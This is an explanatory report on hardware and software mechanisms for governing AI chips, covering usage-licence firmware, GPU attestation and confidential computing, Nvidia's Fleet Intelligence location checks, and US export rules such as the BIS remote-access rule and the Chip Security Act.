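Software can request and sign the files automatically, even when there are many of them. The chip's memory may be a tighter constraint. To stop anyone from using a licence twice, Petrie prefers to record each one in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. The table assumes 100, with one for each licence.

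| Cycles per licence | How long it lasts | Licences a year for 10,000 chips | How long 100 fuses last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 16 hours | 5.4 million | 10 weeks |
| 10^15 | 6.8 days | 540,000 | 1.9 years |
| 10^16 | 68 days | 54,000 | 19 years |

On these assumptions, the example licence would exhaust the fuses well before most owners wanted to replace the chip. Licences ten times larger would solve that problem, but a regulator who stopped issuing them in an emergency might then wait more than two months for the last chips to halt. Owners could prolong the wait by saving up licences, so Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for proof that they have used their existing ones before issuing more.

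If a chip has no suitable memory, it could generate a random number each time it starts and ask the regulator to sign it. The chip then doesn't have to keep a record, but every restart needs a reply from the regulator. Restarts are also a problem for the fuse version, because the chip loses whatever is left of the current licence when it powers down. An operator who shut down a cluster for repairs halfway through the week would lose about half of each chip's allowance.

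Clock cycles measure how long a chip was in use, but reveal little about how much useful arithmetic it did. The 18-day training run in the previous section would need three licences for each of its 10,000 chips. Those licences, like a cloud provider's bills, would not show whether the run had crossed the EU's threshold.

Petrie chose clock cycles anyway, since the aim was to turn chips on or off. Every AI chip can count them, and many have several clocks, which the firmware can compare to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, energy, and data sent to memory or to other chips. Some of these are closer to what a regulator cares about, and using several together would make the meter harder to evade. The regulator would then have to decide how much of each to allow.

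### What the firmware needs from the chip

Petrie's design is only partly software. It depends on hardware that the manufacturer must have built in already, and Petrie rates these features as highly important:

- **Firmware verification**, the signature check described in the first section.
- **Rollback protection**, a record of the oldest acceptable firmware version that can only move forward. Without it, an owner could go back to a version with no licensing.
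- **Protected memory** that keeps its contents when the power is off, for the chip's identity and the record of used licences. Random requests to the regulator can replace the record.

Nvidia's public documentation describes the first two features for the H100, and Petrie infers from the second that the chip must also have some protected memory, though how much of it is free is unknown. A chip without these features would need new hardware, so an update can't add usage limits to every older chip.

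The rest of the system must also meet demanding conditions. The meter must count accurately, and the chip must check it often, as part of operations the chip needs to work. Halting must be hard to disable. The regulator's and manufacturer's signing keys must stay secret, because anyone who obtained either could approve unlimited use. Every firmware release needs thorough testing, since one flawed version could leave chips exposed until their owners installed the next.

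Petrie calls the paper an "opinionated best guess", written without access to the chips' internal designs, and recommends that independent experts attack the system before anyone relies on it. The system's biggest admitted weakness is physical tampering, which firmware can't prevent. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles may be enough to stop a smuggler, but a government laboratory could afford the equipment, and it's unclear whether it could scale up the attack.

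### Petrie's move to circuits

A year later, Petrie proposed a hardware design because firmware can have single points of failure, where compromising one protected component removes the limit on that chip. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its own allowance runs out. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

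Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Every block starts with no allowance when the power comes on, generates a random number and waits for a signed reply. This removes the need for a record of old licences but requires many more signatures. With 1,000 blocks on each chip and two renewals a day, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 20 million licences a day, against 540,000 a year in the firmware example.

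Petrie also points out that the chip would have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each renewal, which could worry the owners of isolated data centres because they couldn't easily be sure the numbers contained no hidden data. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and chip designers would have to fit them among the existing circuits. This design also lacks the main advantage of the earlier one, because it can't be used on existing chips.

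The two could still work in sequence. Petrie planned the firmware licences so that a more secure chip could use the same file format and legal approval process. A regulator could gain experience with firmware while manufacturers developed the hardware. The random requests in the 2025 design would require some changes to the files, but the regulator would still decide which owners may use which chips.

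### Why a limit on purpose is harder

A simple allowance restricts every kind of work, but most regulators would prefer to stop only dangerous training runs. Petrie judged the licensing firmware probably simpler to write than the cryptocurrency-mining limiter Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests more selective limits, such as firmware that refuses to train a model across more than 16 chips, or that trains only models an international authority has approved. To enforce the 16-chip limit, the firmware would have to detect training and determine how many other chips were working on the same job. A meter that counts cycles needs neither piece of information, so it can't fail by misidentifying the purpose of the work.

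Mistakes also do more harm when a chip acts on them automatically. A person could investigate and dismiss the 300 or so false alarms in the previous section's example, but a chip that halted at each one would interrupt legitimate work.

Someone could also approve each job in advance, so that the chip only needs to check a signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this is two to five years away. The approver might need to see a lot of the developer's code to know what the job would do, and the paper warns that the restriction could be very hard to make robust on existing hardware. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves licences for particular models or jobs to future work.

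A chip could also slow down instead of stopping, which would make mistakes less damaging. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 with controls on its internal memory. Making one part of that memory respond eight times slower cut performance by 80% while a language model generated its answer, but had little effect while it processed the user's prompt. Shrinking the same memory to an eighth of its size had roughly the opposite effect. This gives some control over the type of work without a classifier, but both stages are inference, and something else would still have to determine when to slow the chip. The controls would also need new circuits, so an update couldn't add them.

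### Licences that Nvidia already enforces

Some commercial software already slows a chip when a licence is missing. Nvidia sells licences for virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a physical chip. Each virtual machine requests a licence when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, part of its current documentation for AI software, a virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that had a licence but loses contact with the licence server has seven days by default before its performance drops. Performance returns to normal as soon as the machine has a valid licence. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, which covers an older version for workstations and office desktops, describes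 a more gradual penalty, in which programs that use CUDA slow down after 20 minutes and stop working after 24 hours.

The seven-day grace period is almost the same length as Petrie's example licence. But Nvidia's system lets the machine work before the customer has proved it is licensed, so that a network fault doesn't interrupt a paying customer, while Petrie's chip does nothing until it has permission. Nvidia's licence also limits only how many virtual GPUs a customer can run at once, not how much work they do.

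These licences don't have to withstand many attempts to bypass them, because the customers mostly want support and have signed contracts. For some types of use, Nvidia relies on the contract alone. In those cases, according to the older guide, the driver's status report lists the product as licensed even though the software has never obtained a licence. This is harmless for billing, but a regulator would need better evidence. The commercial system shows that licence servers and automatic slowdowns are practical for ordinary businesses, but it is weak evidence that they would stop an owner determined to get round them.

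Intel's On Demand programme came closer to licensing the chip itself. Intel sold server processors with some features switched off, and customers could pay to activate them permanently or according to use. O'Gara and colleagues cite the programme as an example of chip licensing already in commercial use. However, Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had complained about paying again for circuits in processors they had already bought. Nothing in the report suggests that the technology failed, but the complaints suggest that buyers may object to a chip that needs permission to work.

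More than two years after Petrie's proposal, no chip maker is known to have released a usage licence of the kind it described. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that on-chip controls had no working prototypes. The forum user who made the CUDA proposal reports having built a proof of concept, but on an AMD trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor), because CUDA's code is closed. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a compulsory check for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, these companies will have to prove where the chips are, not how much they are used.

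## Can a machine prove what it is running?

A regulator can't rely on training logs or power readings that the operator could fake. Attestation addresses this by having the device sign its report with a key the operator can't read.

Nvidia already offers attestation as part of confidential computing. Its customers mostly want to protect their own secrets, such as a model's parameters, on computers that somebody else controls. A regulator would use the same technology to check up on the customer.

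### From a key in the chip to a pass or fail

Nvidia has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the rest for the H100 from patents, the open part of the driver and their own experiments. The process works as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses. It also issues the chip a certificate, which a series of further certificates links to Nvidia's own root certificate.
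2. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware by computing hashes of it. It combines these with the secret key to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. A verifier, the program that checks the evidence, sends the chip a random number. The chip has to include this number in its report, so the operator can't reuse an old one.
4. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records of its firmware and configuration, along with the version numbers the verifier needs.
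5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates. It uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver's copy, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the others.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means that the chip fails.

Customers can run the verifier themselves or use Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which runs the check in the cloud. According to Nvidia's documentation, the service returns a signed token that the customer can show to others. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says the check typically happens once, at startup. However, Fleet Intelligence can repeat it daily.

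A failed check has consequences only if someone acts on it. A developer who rents chips can keep a model encrypted and release the key only to machines that pass. A regulator could use the same method if it held a key that the operator needed. But this wouldn't work on a company that trains a new model on its own data, because it doesn't need anyone else's key.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

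"Proof of what a machine is running" can refer to any of four claims, and current products support some much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Secret key in the fuses and Nvidia's certificates | Available |
| Its firmware is unmodified | Chip's measurements match Nvidia's reference values | Available |
| A named program is running | Main processor's measurement of the software, plus the chip's report | Available for software loaded at startup, if someone supplies reference values |
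| The program is doing permitted work | Signed records of the model, data and training | Research prototypes |

According to Nvidia's documentation, attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. That proof doesn't cover even the whole driver. In a developer forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that a GPU still passed attestation after they had changed the driver's kernel modules. The reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver delivers, but Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

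Evidence about the driver and everything above it has to come from the computer's main processor. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. The processor measures the virtual machine's software as it loads, then signs the result. Nvidia's confidential computing requires such a processor, so a verifier can ask for reports from both the processor and the GPU. Intel's documentation describes two independent verifiers, one run by Intel for the virtual machine and the other by Nvidia for the GPU. Together, the reports can identify the driver and framework that a machine started with.

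They can't establish that the work is permitted, because that also depends on the model, the data and the rules. Nvidia cautions on its product page that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

### An approved build of PyTorch

Suppose a regulator wants a reliable operation count for the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier. It approves one build, or compiled version, of PyTorch that counts parameters and tokens and signs the total. The operator installs this build in a virtual machine and starts a copy on each of its 1,250 servers. It then sends the regulator the reports from the main processors and GPUs, and all the reports pass.

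The regulator now knows that 10,000 genuine chips with unmodified firmware started up alongside the approved software. It can also trust the log, because altering PyTorch would have changed the measurement. If the log shows 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the regulator can accept that figure without visiting the data centre.

This works only if the operator can't change the software or run other code after startup. Otherwise, the measurement shows only how the machine started. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that avoids this problem by letting users upload data and settings but not code. They choose from a few approved training procedures, currently limited to simple prediction tasks in Google's TensorFlow. The prototype signs a record of each run but doesn't yet use a trusted execution environment.

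A leading AI lab would find such a restriction hard to accept, since its researchers constantly change their training code. To approve every new script, the regulator would have to read the lab's confidential code. If it approved only the general framework, it would learn less about what the lab was doing.

Even an accurate count doesn't show what data was used, because 15 trillion tokens of web pages and 15 trillion tokens of stolen medical records would give the same total. It doesn't show the model's purpose either, since the approved build could train a translation system as easily as a hacking tool. The reports also cover only the 1,250 servers the operator chose to include, and the operator might own another cluster that sends no reports.

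### Who keeps the list of approved builds?

A measurement is useful only if someone has published the value it should have. Nvidia generates reference values with each build of its driver and startup firmware, and keeps them in a central repository. The repository has separate entries for individual versions, including firmware for network cards and switches, according to a page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. Nvidia can maintain the repository because it builds all that software itself.

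PyTorch and the training script are outside Nvidia's control, so someone else would have to approve the complete virtual machine. Nvidia's performance test from July 2026 lists seven pieces of software inside the virtual machine, from the operating system to the encryption library, each with its own version number. If two versions of each were acceptable, the approver would have 128 possible combinations to approve, each with a different measurement.

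The versions also change quickly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used two releases of vLLM over several weeks of testing, and two versions of SGLang, another serving program. One of the SGLang versions included fixes that weren't yet in the standard release.

Someone would have to read the changes in every new build, compile the program and publish its measurement before operators needed it. They would also have to withdraw any build that turned out to have a security flaw. An approved list that was one release behind could reduce the output of operators' chips by a third. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard release of SGLang lost 34–39% of its speed in one single-chip test with confidential computing on, while the version with the fixes lost less than 1% in a similar test on another model.

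Few regulators employ enough engineers to do this every week. The work would probably fall to the framework's maintainers or to cloud companies, and the regulator would then have to trust both their list and Nvidia's.

If a regulator required regular checks through Nvidia's attestation service, Nvidia would also have a record of which chips were in use and roughly where. According to its privacy notice, the service collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU.

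### How many chips, and at what cost?

In April 2026, Ansari rated workload attestation as needing research and development, partly because confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support several chips at once. Nvidia's newer systems do support several chips within a server. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other chips, but the Blackwell generation encrypts both. Gu and colleagues could test only one of the eight H100s in their server, though Nvidia has since added an eight-chip mode for the H100 generation.

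Blackwell servers can protect up to eight GPUs together. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced at the CES trade show in 2026, extends this to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. The 10,000 chips in the example would need 139 such racks.

Within a server, confidential computing can have little effect on speed. Nvidia reported that it reduced inference throughput by between 1% and 7.5% on a model with 397 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 chips. In a good configuration, protection slowed inference by about 1–3%. It slowed training in a common 16-bit number format by 10–13%, and one test with 8-bit numbers by 24%.

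The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The delays come from encrypting what enters and leaves the chip. Each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer, so a program that sends 181 small commands for each step of generating text loses about 2 milliseconds per step. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. The slowdown from encrypting traffic between chips is harder to avoid, since encryption takes up 10–18% of the available bandwidth and chips exchange a lot of data during training.

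At that rate, the 18-day training run would take about two days longer. But Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown only within one server. With confidential computing on, their system blocks the fast, direct route that chips in different servers normally use, so the data has to go through the main processors. They expect a new standard to restore the direct route once hardware supports it. The slowdown across 1,250 servers is unknown and could be much higher than 13%.

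Support also depends on who made the chip. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer attested inference through their APIs either, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of the technology aimed at leading labs. It lets them run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The lab operates and checks the environment itself, and the company that owns the servers can't see inside it.

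Confidential computing could make regulation harder, because many of the monitoring proposals in earlier sections rely on the cloud provider being able to see what its customers are doing. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the host computer, 7.9% of their reads returned a usable value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% with confidential computing on. A provider that wanted to detect training in that mode would probably need a power meter or the customer's cooperation. Unless customers also had to share their attestation reports, a regulator could end up with less information than it has now.

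### Attested audits and training runs

Some research prototypes go further than identifying a program. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving that a particular model achieved a particular score on a safety test. Developers are reluctant to hand over their models, and auditors don't want developers to see the questions in advance, so both sides send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with signed hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

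Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their Amazon system ran on CPU cores and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. They expected a version for GPUs with confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost. Lower overhead would make the method practical for audits, which a developer runs far less often than it answers users.

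Proving how a developer trained a model is harder, partly because the data rarely fits in protected memory and so stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could replace some of it during the run. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hashing each record together with its position as the training program reads it, then multiplying the hashes. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so the program can still shuffle the data, but replacing a record changes the product.

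The final report contains signed hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model. A regulator could use it to confirm that a developer had trained on its declared dataset, without seeing the contents. Someone the regulator trusts would still have to examine that dataset beforehand and record its hash.

On one H100, this made training GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, 5.6% slower. Adapting existing models with 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. These slowdowns are in addition to the overhead of confidential computing. They are encouragingly small, but the model in the worked example is more than 500 times larger than GPT-2, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

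Other methods depend less on the chip. Ansari describes "proof of learning", in which a developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used. An inspector then reruns a few stretches of the training to check that each saved copy leads to the next. The inspector needs access to the data and a cluster that both sides trust, and Ansari rates the method as needing research. Mathematical proofs could avoid the rerun, but Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to verify a single training step of VGG11, a small image-recognition model.

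### Why software rules still depend on the chip

Until such proofs become much faster, attestation can make a software rule credible only by relying on hardware. In the PyTorch example, the regulator trusts the log because the main processor measured the software that wrote it, and trusts the two signed reports because the manufacturers put secret keys in their chips. Nvidia and either Intel or AMD must keep their signing keys secret, publish correct reference values and revoke the certificates of compromised devices. If either company fails to do any of this, the log may be worthless as evidence, even if the rule in PyTorch is written perfectly.

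The manufacturers also designed these protections for customers who distrust the company that runs the computer, whereas a regulator may have to distrust both. The operator may also have the chips in its own building, but Gu et al. and Chantasantitam et al. exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their analyses. Gu et al. report that researchers have broken trusted execution environments from both Intel and AMD, which then needed updates.

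These weaknesses matter most when the operator is a state with its own laboratories. Ansari thinks the gap between commercial attestation and a system that could withstand such a state is substantial but narrowing.

An operator can also refuse to take part. Confidential computing does not guarantee that a machine stays available, and a missing report looks the same whether the server has broken down or is secretly training a model. A regulator would have to investigate long gaps between reports, and for that it would need a separate register of all the chips that should be reporting.

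## What does Nvidia's monitoring software already do?

Nvidia already collects attestation reports from customers' machines through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. The service began as an optional tool for finding overheated or idle chips. Within a year, Nvidia decided to require it for some customers to guard against smuggling. It is probably the closest example of a supplier using software on its customers' machines to support a government's rules. Those rules cover where chips are and who may use them, not whether the work the chips do is safe.

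### From optional tool to requirement

When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that customers would choose whether to install it. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre chips. Early users, such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, gave feedback during development.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive was about to face questions in Congress at the time about China's access to Nvidia's chips.

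Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia didn't say how many chips it has sold in total, so nobody outside the company can tell what share this is. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The chips the service covers are also the least likely to go missing, because their owners enrolled them before Nvidia required it.

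### What the agent collects

A customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent reads the chips' power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and errors, checks the links between chips, and sends the results to a portal in Nvidia's cloud. The customer can use the portal to see all its sites on one dashboard, find chips that are idle or about to fail, and check that every machine has the same driver and firmware.

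The agent is read-only, so it can't change a machine's settings, slow a chip down or switch it off. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of the output to see what it would send. This should reassure customers who worry about surveillance, but it doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the customer, since the customer can alter the agent.

The firmware attestation is better protected than the rest of the output. Once a day, or on request, the agent has each chip attest to its firmware, and Nvidia's attestation service checks the result. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper chips, but doesn't attest them.

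The H100 itself supports attestation, so the restriction seems to come from the service. It still leaves a gap for H100s, which vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling, according to a New York Times report cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Nvidia describes signatures only for the attestation measurements. The power and utilisation figures reach the portal through software on the operator's own server, so the operator could alter them. They are still good enough for finding a failing chip, because the operator has no reason to falsify them for that purpose.

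Several of these readings are among the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. A neocloud could probably run a similar classifier on the same data if the agent took readings often enough. But Nvidia doesn't propose this in its posts about the service, and the stated aim of the November requirement is to verify identity and location.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Proof that a chip is genuine doesn't show where it is. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence estimates location from telemetry and how long signals take to travel. Nvidia's post on the general release describes grouping servers by the site where the customer enrolled them and doesn't mention timing, so it is unclear how far the location check relies on what the customer reports.

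*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares several ways to locate a chip and rates the timing method, which uses signal delay, as the most promising. According to Transformer, GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

A check by signal delay has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
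2. The chip signs a reply that proves its identity.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The landmark takes half of that time and works out the greatest distance a signal could have covered in it.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay. These delays make the estimate less precise, but they can't make the chip seem closer than it is.

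A chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia might instead be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Shenzhen to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond reply would rule Shenzhen out. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could be no more than 1,500 km away.

The reply wouldn't prove that the chip was in Malaysia, though, because Singapore and parts of Thailand and Indonesia are also within 1,000 km. More landmarks would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

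Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which relies on an account in Tech Times. A signal can travel that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy would require a nearby landmark and almost no unexplained delay. It is far better than an export agency needs to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, or even neighbouring countries when the data centres are near the border, as in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore.

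The cost appears modest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Petrie, who designed the usage licence described earlier and used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that this wouldn't be much work. Transformer reports IAPS estimates that the update could cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. Location verification would also need 100 to 500 landmarks, at about $25,000 a year each.

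The landmarks would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, or $25 to $125 a year for each of the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers. That is a tiny fraction of a chip's price. Using existing cloud servers as landmarks might lower the cost further, since a demonstration with H100s used Google's.

The reply to a landmark is trustworthy only if nobody else has the chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to obtain its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

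Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or what for. A chip in Kuala Lumpur responds to a landmark server just as quickly whether its user is in the next room or in Beijing, and whether it is training a weapons model or forecasting the weather.

### What happens if an operator stops reporting?

Since the agent can't stop a chip, pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere. The first source is Nvidia's control of supply. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence is now a condition of purchase for neoclouds outside the United States, and demand for the chips still exceeds supply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia wants to see each neocloud's customers and their capacity needs before allocating chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them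 runs late. It declined to comment on the report.

This pressure seems to work on companies that want to keep buying. International Computer Concepts is an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Its vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped the company get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". The company has also won an award in Nvidia's partner programme, so it has its standing as a partner to protect.

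Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there. Inspectors can count chips even where the agent isn't installed, but visits are slow, and a company with advance warning can prepare for them. BIS has stronger powers because it can refuse an export licence. The software supplies evidence, which is much better on some questions than on others.

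| What an auditor might ask | Best available evidence | Does Fleet Intelligence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia chip? | Attestation | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Is it in a permitted country? | Signal delay or a site visit | Reportedly, by signal delay |
| Who is renting it? | The neocloud's customer and billing records | No |
| What is it running? | Training logs and attested software | No, though its telemetry gives clues |

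Nvidia hasn't said what it will do to operators that decline to install the tool, according to Voltgrid News. It also hasn't given a deadline, listed the chips the requirement covers, or said whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

If a neocloud removed the agent, its chips would keep working at full speed, but Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped. Nvidia would probably question the customer first, since the cause might be harmless. It could also send an inspector, hold back the next order or inform BIS.

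All of these responses depend on the customer planning to stay in business. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. By the time Nvidia followed up on the missing reports, it might have no customer left to deny a second order, and the chips would be running in China without the agent.

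If the shell company had never enrolled its chips, nobody would expect reports from them. Nvidia or BIS could notice that the reports were missing only with a separate register of all the chips sold abroad. With that register, investigators could start looking for a smuggled chip within days instead of waiting for it to turn up at a market.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company can use a chip remotely while it stays in Malaysia. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to prevent companies from getting round chip export limits by renting computing power abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the details.

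The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

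Computing power counts as significant above 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's points are its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 points (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centres with linked networks that share work count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites.

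The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter has to report the transaction. Rudometkin told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced additional compliance requirements.

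Location checks can help BIS enforce the licences for these five countries, since they may reveal that a chip has moved on to China. They do little to help enforce the control on remote access, which depends on the customer's identity and ownership. Evidence of these is in contracts and billing records, which may be why Nvidia reportedly also wants to see customer lists. Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide and supports legislation to give it a firmer legal basis.

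The rule also has little to do with safety. It limits how much computing power a data centre can offer certain customers at any one time, not what they do with it or how much they use in total. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take just over a year to do the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra obligations can begin. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of that size without its provider reaching the rule's threshold. A provider would exceed the threshold by renting 1,000 H100s to a harmless weather service. The same rule abolished an export classification for AI model parameters, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 but its successor never enforced.

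### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over feasibility

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that it could drop. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require some form of verification. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version.

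That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and these must be as reliable as is practicable with techniques that exist when the bill becomes law. It can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic inspections qualify. The Commerce Department could therefore choose location software, but the bill doesn't require it.

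The provision that would help most with missing reports would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to repair any fault. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering. A gap in the reports would then have a defined legal consequence, which Nvidia's requirement apparently lacks so far.

Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two criticisms of the bill that are easy to check against its text. The first is that it calls for periodic inspections but doesn't say they must be unannounced, so an operator might have time to prepare. The second is that it is slow. The original version allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, and under the March version a separate process for stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Another clause would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record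 the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which could give investigators the register they would need.

Nothing in the bill would require a chip to stop working. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a passage that says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That passage does not forbid kill switches, although the page says the bill does.

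The Chip Security Act was not law as of early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions of the defence bill that existed in October, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senators have been considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for their version. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

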